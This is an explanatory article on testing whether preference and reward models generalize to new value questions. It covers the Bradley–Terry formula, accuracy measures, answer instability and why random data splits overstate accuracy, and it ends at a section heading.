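# Testing whether preference models generalize to new value questions

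## Preference models and how they are tested

A preference model is trained on human judgments to predict which option a person or group will prefer or endorse. Companies that build chatbots use such models to steer what a language model writes, and survey researchers use them to estimate answers that respondents never gave. The predictions are most useful where nobody has collected judgments yet, so users need to know how accurate the model is there. But developers usually report a score on a test set, which is part of the collected judgments that they kept out of training.

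What that score shows depends on the questions in the test set. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) assembled 2,922 questions about British public policy and sorted them by topic. One topic held 25 questions on food taxes, such as "Should there be a tax on junk food?" Another covered smoking, including bans on cigarettes and e-cigarettes. A developer might train a preference model on judgments from only these two topics, hold back a few questions at random, and find that the model picks the statement people prefer 75% of the time. That score would measure the model's accuracy only on food taxes and smoking. Statements that please opponents of a cigarette ban probably also please opponents of an e-cigarette ban, and much of the model's score could come from this overlap. If a transport ministry then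 used the model to predict reactions to statements on re-nationalising the railways, it might do just as well, or barely better than chance.

Questions of this kind are called value questions because their answers depend on what people care about as well as on facts. An issue is a group of value questions about the same matter, such as taxes on unhealthy food. The railways are a new issue for the imaginary model, though people can disagree about where one issue ends and the next begins.

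### What goes in and what comes out

Preference models are trained on comparisons, each consisting of a question or prompt, two candidate answers, and a record of which answer someone preferred. Bakker's team derived its comparisons from ratings. Participants in groups of four or five each wrote a short opinion on a question, and a language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept. For the training data, each participant rated six of these statements for agreement on a seven-point scale, which gave 15 possible pairs. The team excluded raters who contradicted themselves when they saw the same statement twice, and dropped pairs whose ratings were within one point of each other. The final model was trained on the remaining 10,434 comparisons. It takes a question, one person's opinion and one statement, and outputs a number for how likely that person is to agree with the statement.

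Most preference models are not given the person's opinion. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which the model reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number for the answer's quality. Developers typically start from a finished language model and add a small layer that converts its last internal state into that number. Because the model has no information about the person, it ranks answers the same way for everyone. If 70% of people prefer answer A, the model will be wrong about at least 30% of them, however well it has learned.

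### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn scores into predictions, most developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each option has a hidden strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Write each strength as the exponential of a score r, and the formula becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

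The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

In training, the developer adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

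loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

Suppose the question is about a sugar tax. Statement A supports a tax that pays for school meals, and the model scores it 1.2. Statement B opposes any tax and scores 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model gives A a 69% chance of being chosen. The loss is 0.37 if the participant chooses A and 1.17 if they choose B. Choosing B also leads to an adjustment of the score gap that is more than twice as strong (0.69 against 0.31) and in the opposite direction. Training consists of many thousands of these adjustments.

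Adding 10 to both scores does not change the formula's prediction. Since people choose between answers to the same question, adding 10 to every score on railways would not change any predictions either. A railway statement that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily better than a tobacco statement that scores 1, and a sensible test compares answers within a question. The formula also places all options on a single scale, so if A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time, A must beat C 83% of the time. Real populations may not fit this pattern, and majorities can even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, which seems about right.

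A reward model is a preference model whose score is used to train a language model or to select among its outputs. In Bakker's system, which used the score for selection, a language model wrote 16 candidate statements, the reward model scored each one for every member of the group, and the program kept the statement with the highest average. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, made this method standard. In both procedures, the reward model is used to score text that no human has judged.

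### Measures of accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the answer the person preferred. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, count a tie as half a success, so a model that gives every answer the same score gets 50%, the same as guessing. Malik and colleagues show the model one good answer among four, so guessing gets only 25%, and an accuracy of 60% is respectable in that format but weak in pairwise tests.

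The measure doesn't account for confidence, so a gap of 0.01 in the right direction counts as much as a gap of 5. It also depends on which comparisons the tester includes. Bakker and colleagues left near-ties out of training but removed only exact ties from the evaluation. The test would presumably have been easier without the near-ties.

A preference model cannot always reach 100% accuracy, because the people who label the comparisons disagree. In the InstructGPT work, the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A model can score higher than that by always choosing the majority answer. If a share p of labelers backs the majority answer on every comparison, two labelers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.726 when p is about 0.84. If some comparisons are more contested than others, the average p is lower for the same rate of agreement.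 A model that knows nothing about the individual labeler could therefore reach at most about 84% on such data, so a score in the low seventies is closer to the maximum than it looks.

Survey researchers often predict a single yes-or-no answer rather than rank a pair. Accuracy can be misleading for this task. If 80% of respondents favour a smoking ban, a model that always outputs "yes" is 80% accurate but does not distinguish supporters from opponents. Researchers therefore usually report the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a model gives two supporters of the ban 0.9 and 0.6, and three opponents 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. It ranks five of the six supporter–opponent pairs correctly, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing and always outputting "yes" both give an AUC of 0.5, whatever the share of supporters.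 *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023) reports an AUC of 0.868 for filling in individual answers missing from a survey. In a related task, the researchers scrambled the numerical representations of the questions, so that the model no longer had the right wording attached to each answer, and the AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.509, close to chance.

Some models predict the answers of groups instead of individuals. The evaluation data in *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) contain 2,088 survey questions and 28,763 country–question items, each with the distribution of answers in that country. A natural measure for such data is the correlation between predicted and actual group averages, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0, on average, for random guesses. With few groups, guesses can score well by chance. For five countries, the correlation of random guesses has a standard deviation of about 0.5.

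Correlation can overstate a model's accuracy in other ways. Predictions that are all 20 points too high still correlate perfectly with the true values, which is a reason to report the average error too. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) does this when it compares a model's answers with a country's measured values. A model that predicted only the worldwide average for each question, with no information about any country, could also correlate well when all 28,763 items are pooled, because some positions are popular everywhere.

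### Training, validation and test sets

Developers normally divide their data into three parts. They train the model on the training set and use the validation set to make decisions along the way, such as how long to train. If a developer tries fifty settings and keeps the one with the best validation score, that score is too high because the setting was partly selected for luck. The test set gives a score free of that selection only if the developer doesn't use it until all these decisions have been made.

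When data are scarce, k-fold cross-validation makes better use of them. The developer splits the data into k parts and trains k separate models, leaving out a different part each time. The developer then tests each model on the part left out of its training and averages the k scores. Every item is used for testing exactly once, but training k models takes a lot of compute when the models are large.

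Preference data can be divided into training and test sets in different ways. The InstructGPT researchers divided their labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, in rotation. Accuracy was 69.6% on labelers outside the training groups and 72.4% on those inside. The difference of almost three points estimates how much accuracy falls when a model is tested on new people. A model could pass that test and still fail on a new issue, because the experiment held out labelers but did not deliberately hold out topics. The researchers also divided the prompts by the customer who submitted them, so that all of a customer's prompts went into the same set.

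### How preference data hang together

Preference data violate the textbook assumption that the items in a test set are independent, because several comparisons share a prompt, several prompts share an issue, and one person answers many of them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected the Community Alignment dataset in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, and at least ten people judged the same answers for each of 2,582 prompts.

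| What items share | Example | How much they share |
|---|---|---|
| An issue | Food taxes | 25 questions (Bakker and colleagues) |
| A question or prompt | "Should there be a tax on junk food?" | Up to 15 comparisons from each participant (Bakker and colleagues) |
| A person | One participant in a study | Four questions in a session (Bakker and colleagues); a median of 67 comparisons (Zhang and colleagues) |

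The same participant may judge statements on prisons, plastics and vaccination in one sitting. If a developer splits the training and test data by issue, the same people can therefore appear in both sets. Splitting by person can likewise leave the same issues in both.

The dependence can cause overfitting. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that when the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together as separate items, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, learning peculiarities of the training items that did not carry over to others. Each answer appeared in several comparisons, so the model trained on it several times in one pass. Keeping all comparisons from a prompt together in one training step prevented the overfitting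 and substantially improved accuracy on the validation set.

The relevant size of a dataset therefore depends on the claim being tested. PLURAL, the dataset of Agarwal and colleagues, contains about 500,000 comparisons, which language models wrote to match the survey answers of real respondents. These comparisons draw on 2,000 people and 41 groups of survey questions, so the relevant sample is 2,000 for a claim about new people but at most 41 for a claim about new issues. A developer who sets aside a quarter of the question groups has about ten from which to estimate performance on new issues. Some datasets cannot be divided in certain ways. HH, an older collection of 169,352 comparisons from only 115 annotators, cannot be used to test a model on new people because, according to Zhang and colleagues, it is not broken down by annotator.

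The simplest procedure, a random split, ignores all these ties, so comparisons closely related to the test items end up in training. A developer could instead keep all comparisons from the same prompt, person or issue on one side of the split, or train on older judgments and test on newer ones. The same model on the same data can therefore have several different accuracies, all correctly computed. The ministry with its railway question can use only an estimate of accuracy on issues absent from training. Which way of splitting preference data gives a sound one?

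## What makes a value question new

A question is new only in relation to a training set. Re-nationalising the railways is a new issue for a model trained on questions about food taxes and smoking, but not for one trained on questions about transport policy. Newness also comes in degrees. A test question may repeat a training question in other words, share only its subject, or share nothing except the considerations people weigh in answering, such as health, cost or personal freedom.

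### Four grades of novelty

The table grades four test questions for a model whose training covered only junk-food taxes and smoking.

| Grade | Test question | What carries over from training |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Should the government tax junk food?" | The whole question, in slightly different words |
| New question on a known issue | "Should a junk-food tax pay for school sports?" | The issue and most of the arguments about it |
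| New issue, familiar considerations | "Should shops stop selling alcohol at 10 p.m.?" | The conflict between health and freedom of choice |
| New issue, new consideration or trade-off | "Should zoos keep elephants?" | Very little, since animal welfare played no part in training |

A correct prediction on a reworded question shows only that the model can handle the change in wording. To predict answers about late-night alcohol sales, the model needs to have learned how people weigh health against freedom, and knowing their views on tobacco may not be enough. Predicting answers about the elephants requires what ecologists call extrapolation, which is prediction outside the range of conditions in the data, rather than interpolation within that range.

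Research on organ allocation makes the last grade precise, because the researchers chose the considerations themselves. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Eight features described each patient, among them the years of life to be gained, the number of child dependents and past violent crimes. To estimate how hard each choice was for a participant, the researchers used a version of the Bradley–Terry formula in which a patient's score is a weighted sum of the features:

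log(P(A chosen) / P(B chosen)) = sum over features of weight × (A's value − B's value)

Suppose that in every training comparison the two patients had the same criminal record. The difference on that feature would always be zero, so any weight on crime would fit the data equally well, and the comparisons would offer no basis for predicting a choice between a patient with a record and one without. A new trade-off between familiar features is a milder problem. If some training comparisons varied only life years and others varied only dependents, the developer could learn that a participant favours more of each, but very little about how many extra life years outweigh one dependent. A preference model built on a language model may still do better, since the language model was probably trained on text about crime and transplants.

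Real policy questions don't come with a list of features, and some are hard to grade for novelty. "Ban cigarettes" and "ban e-cigarettes" are worded almost identically, and many people will answer both the same way. But someone who quit smoking by vaping may want cigarettes banned and e-cigarettes kept legal. The two are separate questions on the same issue, and a developer who merged them as duplicates couldn't test whether the model can tell them apart.

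Questions about trans-fat bans and compulsory vaccination share few words, but both involve paternalism, or whether the state may override people's choices for their own good. Vaccination raises no new issue for someone who objects to all paternalism. But it also protects other people and involves an injection, so someone who cares mainly about contagion or bodily autonomy will judge it on considerations that don't arise with trans fats. The same question can therefore raise familiar issues for some respondents and new ones for others, and how new it is depends on what influences the people whose judgments the model predicts.

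### New people and new periods

A question can also be old while the person or the date is new. *AI-Augmented Surveys* treats the question, the respondent and the year as separate inputs. The General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, asked about busing Black and white schoolchildren in 17 waves between 1972 and 1996 and then dropped the question. When Gallup asked a closely matched question in 2019, it was an old question in a new period. A question the survey asks its regular sample for the first time is new, even if each respondent has already answered dozens of others.

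A model tested on new people has an advantage over one tested on new questions, because it can learn from other people's answers to the same questions. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gave a language model interviews and survey answers from American adults and had it predict each person's answers to other survey questions. Without further training, the model was right 69.0% of the time. After training on other participants' answers to the same questions, it was right 75.2% of the time on people outside the training set. Some of that six-point gain may come from practice at the task. The rest comes from information about how other people answered the question, which nobody has for a question that is really new. A test that holds out only people includes this advantage in its score.

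The ministry's railway question could be new in all three ways at once. A developer who changes the issue, the people and the year together cannot tell which change caused any drop in accuracy.

### Measuring the distance between questions

Looking for shared word sequences is the least compute-intensive way to compare two questions. A program cuts each question into runs of, say, five words, and flags any test question that shares a run with a training question. This finds copies but few paraphrases. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) discusses two prompts that ask how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The prompts mean the same thing but share only four words, never two in a row. The method can just as easily flag questions about different subjects, since "Should the government ban the" could begin questions on fireworks, fox hunting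 or fracking.

Text embeddings cope better with paraphrase. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. But embeddings depend strongly on topic, so the two cigarette bans would almost certainly get a high score, and trans fats and vaccination a low one. The measure is therefore likely to mislead in both hard cases.

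Similarity can still give a rough idea of how far a whole test set lies from the training data. In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) found each test prompt's highest cosine similarity to any training prompt and averaged these values over the test set. They trained models on public votes to predict, from a prompt alone, whether an expensive language model would give a better answer than a cheap one. A set of open-ended questions had an average similarity of 0.61 to the training data, and the best model beat random choice by 22% on the researchers' summary measure. The best model did 4% worse than random on a set of school mathematics problems, with a similarity of 0.49, and 5% better on a multiple-choice exam, with a similarity of 0.48. The models therefore did best on the most similar test set, but did worse on the mathematics problems than on the slightly less similar exam.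 Three test sets that also differ in format are weak evidence for a general rule.

Correlation between people's answers is a better measure of how new a question is. If people who favour one policy tend to favour another, a model can use their answers on the first to predict their answers on the second, however the questions are worded. *AI-Augmented Surveys* reports that in the General Social Survey, answers on same-sex marriage correlate at 0.645 and 0.628 with answers to two other questions about homosexuality. Even the stronger correlation leaves 58% of the variance unexplained (1 − 0.645²). But two questions may correlate because voters follow their party on both, even if the questions involve no common considerations, and the correlation could disappear when a party changes its position. A question on which nearly everyone agrees may also correlate with nothing, because the answers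 vary so little.

The larger difficulty is that a developer cannot calculate the correlation for a question that nobody has answered. The developer can still use correlations to design a test, because people have already answered the held-out questions. But the developer cannot check whether the railway question is as far from the training data as those questions were. A small pilot would help. If 100 people answered the railway question along with some of the old ones, the developer could estimate each correlation to within about 0.2.

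Experts can label questions without anyone answering them. A panel lists the values at stake in each question, and a question counts as distant if its list contains a value that no training question had. Labels could reveal the link between trans fats and vaccination that embeddings are likely to miss. But they do not measure how much weight people give each value, and the result depends heavily on how finely the panel divides values. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard instrument in moral psychology, covers five concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. If the panel used only those five, almost every issue would look familiar after a few dozen training questions, while a list of several hundred would make almost every issue look new.

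Answer correlation is probably the best of these measures where the data exist. For unanswered questions, labels and embeddings together seem a reasonable substitute, particularly if the developer first checks how well they agree with answer correlation on questions people have answered.

### Finding near-duplicates

Rewordings are the easiest grade to detect. Developers usually look for them with a cosine similarity cut-off, but there is no agreed value. Ong and colleagues discarded test prompts with a similarity of 0.95 or more to a training prompt, *AI-Augmented Surveys* uses 0.85 to match questions from different surveys, and Ghafouri and colleagues used 0.9 for one dataset and 0.7 for another. A developer cannot simply reuse one of these cut-offs, because they come from different embedding models whose similarity scales may not match.

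A low cut-off also catches questions that are merely related. At 0.7, Ghafouri's team found seven pairs of prompts that the same people had rated for harm. On closer reading, three pairs were equivalent, but in the other four, one prompt was clearly more harmful than the other. *AI-Augmented Surveys* uses embeddings to pick out candidate pairs, then a language model to judge whether the two questions measure the same thing or only share a topic. This is probably the right procedure for most preference data, with a person checking a sample of the model's judgments.

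A model's inputs can contain the answer to a test question even when they don't include the question itself. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with their interview questions, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one in ten of the survey questions they scored, because people had mentioned it while talking about something else.

### Whether people have a preference to predict

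All of this assumes that people have a view on the new issue. Two older lines of research give reason to doubt that, and Ghafouri and colleagues apply both to preference data. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several issues, people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly correlated. Many respondents seemed to answer without having an opinion. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

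In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people would choose bet A over bet B and then put a higher price on B. The direction of their preference depended on how the experimenters asked. Slovic later described preferences as constructed, meaning that people assemble them on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. This matters for preference models. Bakker's team, for example, derived its comparisons from ratings, and some comparisons might have gone the other way if participants had chosen between statements directly.

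Both problems should be worst on new issues, where people have had no reason to make up their minds. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further, arguing that interaction with an AI system helps form the preferences the system is meant to satisfy. If so, a ministry that circulated a model's top-ranked statement on the railways might create some of the support the model had predicted.

Current preference data contain many unstable answers. Ghafouri's team examined PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers on a 100-point scale, and found 683 pairs in which one person had rated near-identical exchanges. The scores differed by 15 points or more in 20% of these pairs. One participant rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, scores for equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points in 17%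 of 281 cases. One person rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0.

Prediction is still possible despite these findings. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry formula can represent as a probability of 0.75. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this approach for preferences that people construct from real considerations, but not for non-attitudes, where there is no preference to estimate, or for answers that shift with wording and presentation order, which a model should not learn to imitate.

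Another reply is that erratic answers cancel out in a large group, and the ministry wants to know about the public rather than one voter. The PluriHarms data are some evidence against this. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the rest, and excluding highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of this pattern, though, because a person who rates everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

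Developers might try to correct for such effects. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) asks whether the "true" values that corrections are supposed to recover are real, and warns that someone could use corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. A more modest target, which avoids the problem, is to predict the distribution of answers that a particular population would give to a particular wording and format. This works well enough for constructed preferences, but for non-attitudes a model might learn only people's habits of answering, such as a tendency to agree.

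### The limit set by repeated answers

A model cannot reliably match people's judgments if the same people answer the same question differently from one time to the next. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, measured how much people's answers to moral dilemmas change. They asked 288 people, nearly all British, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six scenarios. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". Six to eight days later, they judged the same scenarios again, with only the characters' names changed.

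The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66 on average. About half of the ratings (49%) changed, typically by two points, and 14% crossed the midpoint, meaning the person now favoured the opposite action. Between 8% and 20% of ratings reversed in this way, depending on the scenario, and 54% of participants reversed at least one. Good reasons seem to explain few of these changes. Participants who reported changing their minds after thought or discussion accounted for only 17% of the shifts between the first two rounds. In a third round, people who had changed a rating before were more likely to change it again.

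Sacrificial dilemmas are designed to be difficult, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found similar correlations in earlier studies of other moral questionnaires. They also concede that some of the instability may be measurement error, and that people might judge more consistently in real life. This makes little difference to a developer, because the test set contains the recorded answers, errors included. Instability also affects measurements of the distance between questions. If answers to the same question correlate at only 0.66 when it is repeated, a correlation of 0.6 between two different questions may be nearly as high as unstable answers allow.

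*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) estimates the limit more directly. In its larger study, 52 people saw the same kidney comparisons up to 20 times over two weeks. The paper defines stability as the share of occasions on which a person made their more frequent choice. A model that always predicts that choice is right exactly that often, and to do better it would need information about what changes from one occasion to the next. Stability was at least 99% on three comparisons where almost everyone agreed, and between 86% and 88% on three contested ones. These figures slightly overstate stability, since a person who flipped a coin 20 times would appear about 59% stable rather than 50%.

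People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste does not appear to have caused the instability. Answers were least stable when a participant's own weights gave the two patients similar scores. Boerstler and colleagues point out that such a participant may be indifferent between the two, which is a settled view that produces changeable answers.

Most studies ask each question only twice and report how often the two answers match. This match rate is usually lower than the best accuracy a model could reach. If everyone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 86% of the time, independently on each occasion, the two answers match only 76% of the time, but a model could be right 86% of the time. If instead 48% of the answers are coin flips and the rest never change, the match rate is again 76%, but the best possible accuracy is also 76%. Without more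 repetitions, the developer knows only that the limit is between 76% and 86%. People who remember their first answer may also repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are.

Park and colleagues found that participants matched their own survey answers 79.5% of the time after two weeks, while the best model matched them 75.2% of the time. The model's accuracy was 95% of the participants' own, but by these calculations the highest possible accuracy could be well above 79.5%. Such figures are also hard to compare between studies. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for simulating individual survey respondents, reports repeat accuracy of 81.72%, but its measure gives partial credit for numerical answers that are close.

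People's inconsistency limits how accurately a model can predict their answers, and that limit is unlikely to be the same for old and new issues. Keswani and colleagues repeated six kidney comparisons over three to five sessions with 404 people, who changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved several trade-offs. Models trained on these choices had error rates 5–16% higher for participants whose answers were unstable than for those whose answers were stable. If, for example, a model's accuracy falls from 75% on familiar issues to 68% on new ones, the model may have failed to generalize, or people may be less sure what they think about the new issues. To separate the two explanations, the developer would have to ask the same people some questions of each kind twice.

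## Why random splits overstate accuracy

A preference model may be less accurate on new issues than on familiar ones. A random split will usually hide this difference, because few, if any, of the issues in its test set are absent from the training set. How much this raises the score depends on how much the judgments on one issue have in common. A simple model of the judgments makes this relationship exact.

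### A formula for the inflation

Suppose people rate statements for agreement, as they did for Bakker's team, and a developer wants to predict the ratings. Treat each rating as a sum of three parts:

rating = predictable part + issue effect + noise

The predictable part is what the developer's model can infer from the text using rules that hold on every issue. For example, people might prefer moderate wording on any subject. The issue effect is the same for all ratings on one issue, and the model can't infer it from the text. For example, a recent health campaign might lead people to rate statements on food taxes higher than the wording alone would suggest. The noise differs from one rating to the next.

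Let s be the variance of the issue effects and e the variance of the noise, and assume that the model has learned the predictable part perfectly. On a new issue, the model has no information about the issue effect, so its best prediction of that effect is zero, the average over all issues. Its expected squared error is then e + s.

On a familiar issue, the training set contains m ratings. Subtracting the predictable part from each rating leaves the issue effect plus some noise, and the average of these m remainders estimates the issue effect. An average of a few noisy numbers is unreliable, so the best estimate pulls it towards zero by multiplying it by ms/(e + ms). The remaining uncertainty about the issue effect has variance se/(e + ms). The expected squared error on another rating from the same issue is therefore:

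e + se/(e + ms)

If s and e are both 1 and m is 9, the error is 1.1 on the familiar issue and 2.0 on a new one. If a developer had ten ratings per issue and ran ten-fold cross-validation with random folds, each training set would contain about nine of the ratings on each issue. The developer would report an error of 1.1, but the model's error on a new issue, such as the railways, would be 2.0.

| Training ratings on the issue (m) | Squared error if s = 1 | Squared error if s = 0.1 |
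|---|---|---|
| 0 (a new issue) | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| 9 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| 99 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The noise variance is 1 throughout the table. When s is 1, a single training rating on the issue removes half of the avoidable error, so a developer who deletes all but a few of the related training items will still get an inflated score. When s is 0.1, the inflation cannot exceed 0.1, however many related items the training set contains.

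The value of s depends on the model as well as the data, because the issue effect includes only what the model cannot infer from the text. A language model trained on years of newspaper articles may already predict that smoking bans are popular, so its s could be small and a random split might overstate its accuracy only slightly. A smaller model trained from scratch on the same comparisons could have a much larger s.

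The figure of 2.0 also assumes that the model doesn't apply effects learned on other issues to a new one. If it applied the effect it had learned on food taxes to the railways, its guesses would have a variance of 0.9 and be unrelated to the railway ratings. The expected squared error would then be 2.9, which is worse than ignoring the issue effect.

Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, derive a general formula for this kind of bias when predictions are weighted sums of the training outcomes. The bias is twice the difference between the covariance of prediction and outcome in the cross-validation and the same covariance in the intended use. In the example, these covariances are 0.9 and 0, so the bias is 1.8, the difference between 1.1 and 2.9.

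Even when items are dependent, random cross-validation is provably unbiased if future items will be related to the training items in the same way as the held-out items are. For example, a health ministry could rely on the figure of 1.1 if it wanted to predict ratings of further statements on food taxes and smoking.

### Memorizing the popular side

In a comparison between two railway statements, an effect that makes every railway statement more popular cancels out, so only an advantage for one side of the issue over the other matters.

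Suppose a dataset covers 50 issues, and each comparison pairs a statement supporting a policy with one opposing it. On every issue, 80% of people favour the same side. This majority supports the policy on half of the issues and opposes it on the rest, and the text gives no clue which side is popular. With plenty of training comparisons on each issue, a model can memorize the popular side. It will then score about 80% on a random split and 50% on new issues.

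Memorizing takes very little data. A model that sees one training comparison per issue and copies the outcome has an expected accuracy of 68% on a random split. Taking a majority vote raises this to 74% with three comparisons per issue and 79% with nine.

A random split also cannot distinguish memorizing from more useful kinds of learning. In a variant of the example, a careful reader could infer the popular side from the text on half of the issues. A model that had learned to do this and had memorized the other half would score 80% on a random split, and so would a model that had memorized everything. On new issues, the first model would score 65% and the second 50%. Subtracting a standard correction from random-split scores wouldn't help, because the two models need different corrections.

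### Dependent errors and misleading predictors

Ecologists encountered this problem earlier, because measurements from neighbouring places, consecutive years or the same animal tend to be alike. *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) reviews the field's experience and describes two mechanisms behind the problem.

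One reason is that the model's errors can depend on each other. In their example, a researcher predicts the yearly size of an antelope population from rainfall. Unmeasured influences that change slowly also affect the population, so if the model's prediction is too low in one year, it will probably be too low in the next. When a random split puts one of these years in the training set and the other in the test set, the test is not independent of the training data.

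The health campaign has the same effect in preference data. A model with no information about the campaign would underestimate support for food taxes in both training and test comparisons. The developer can check for this by averaging the model's errors for each issue. If the averages differ from zero by more than chance would explain, the model is missing something that comparisons on the same issue share.

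The other reason is that a model can overfit to the groups in its data by using predictors that merely correlate with them. Roberts and colleagues imagine a lizard species that spread gradually through a chain of islands, so that nearby islands have similar populations. Nearby islands also have similar climates, so a model with climate data would use climate to predict where the lizards live, even if it didn't affect them. The predictions would work well on these islands but could fail completely on another chain.

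In preference data, the words of a statement can identify its issue, as "vaping" does almost perfectly. If most people in the training data favour a ban, the model can learn to raise the score of any statement that mentions vaping with disapproval, without learning why people want the ban. Features with no obvious link to an issue can have the same effect. If the statements for a smoking ban happened to be longer than those against it, length would predict preferences on smoking but mislead the model on railways.

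Ecography's *Structure in your data can undermine your model validations* (2017), a short summary on the journal's website, calls this kind of overfitting the more sinister problem because it doesn't show up in the errors. Once the model has learned the issue effect through words like "vaping", its average error on each issue will be close to zero, so a developer who checked the errors by issue would find nothing wrong. A random split wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the word and the popular side go together in the test set as they do in training. The developer has to remove a whole issue from training to break the link.

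### Simulated landscapes with a known error

Scores usually fall when researchers block the data, but a lower score is not necessarily more accurate. Finding out which estimate is right requires knowing the true error, so Roberts and colleagues simulated 100 landscapes, each a grid of 50 by 50 cells. The abundance of an imaginary species depended on four environmental variables, through interactions, upper limits and a disease that excluded the species from some cells. The variables changed gradually across the grid, so neighbouring cells had similar values.

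The researchers trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on each landscape and used it to predict the other 99. The same rules had produced every landscape, but each had independent geography, so the error on the other 99 was the true error for predictions in a new place. The researchers then tried to estimate that error from one landscape at a time by testing the model on its own training cells, on random folds, on square or rectangular blocks, and on single cells after removing all the cells around them from training. Random folds gave errors that were much too low, while the blocks and the single cells with their surroundings removed came much closer to the true error.

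Mahoney, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches*, repeated the simulation with a wider range of methods. They report the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) and how often each method's estimate fell within a target range containing the middle 90% of the true errors.

| How the error was estimated | Average estimate | Estimates in the target range |
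|---|---|---|
| Prediction of other landscapes (true error) | 0.715 | 90% |
| Model's own training cells | 0.189 | 0% |
| Random folds | 0.440 | 2% |
| Clusters of cells, best setting | 0.694 | 60% |
| Square blocks, best setting | 0.738 | 61% |

Random folds understated the true error by 38%. The blocked and clustered estimates were about right on average, but individual estimates varied a lot. Across all the settings Mahoney and colleagues tried, 37% of clustered estimates and 28% of blocked estimates fell within the target range. Even the best settings missed it about 40% of the time, and the researchers could identify those settings only because they knew the true error. Some settings overestimated the error, for example when using only two clusters left too little data for training. These results are strong evidence against using random folds to estimate error in new places, but they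 don't mean that every blocked split will estimate it accurately.

The two studies differ on whether testing on single cells works. Roberts and colleagues found that it worked once the buffer of removed cells was wide enough. Mahoney and colleagues found that it rarely worked, with an average estimate of only 0.524 for their widest buffer. Part of the difference may come from how errors are averaged. If a researcher calculates a root-mean-square error for each single-cell fold and averages the results, the average is the mean absolute error, which is normally smaller than the root-mean-square error across all the cells.

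Rabinowicz and Rosset object that Roberts and colleagues recommend blocking regardless of what the predictions are for. This objection is only partly justified, because Roberts and colleagues accept that random folds may give a fair estimate if the model will predict only for the places or animals already in the data. But they leave out this condition in their general recommendation to use blocks wherever the data have a dependence structure.

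Rabinowicz and Rosset prefer to keep random folds and add a correction to the result. This leaves more data for training than some forms of blocking, but the researcher has to estimate the covariances, and the correction does not cover neural networks. *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (2025) extends the approach to classifiers and deep learning. Holding out whole issues is likely to remain simpler for most developers of preference models.

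The same rules governed the imaginary species in every landscape, but people may judge railways by considerations that never came up on food taxes. Blocking by issue estimates the average error over issues like those in the dataset, so the estimate may not apply to railways.

### The range of dependence

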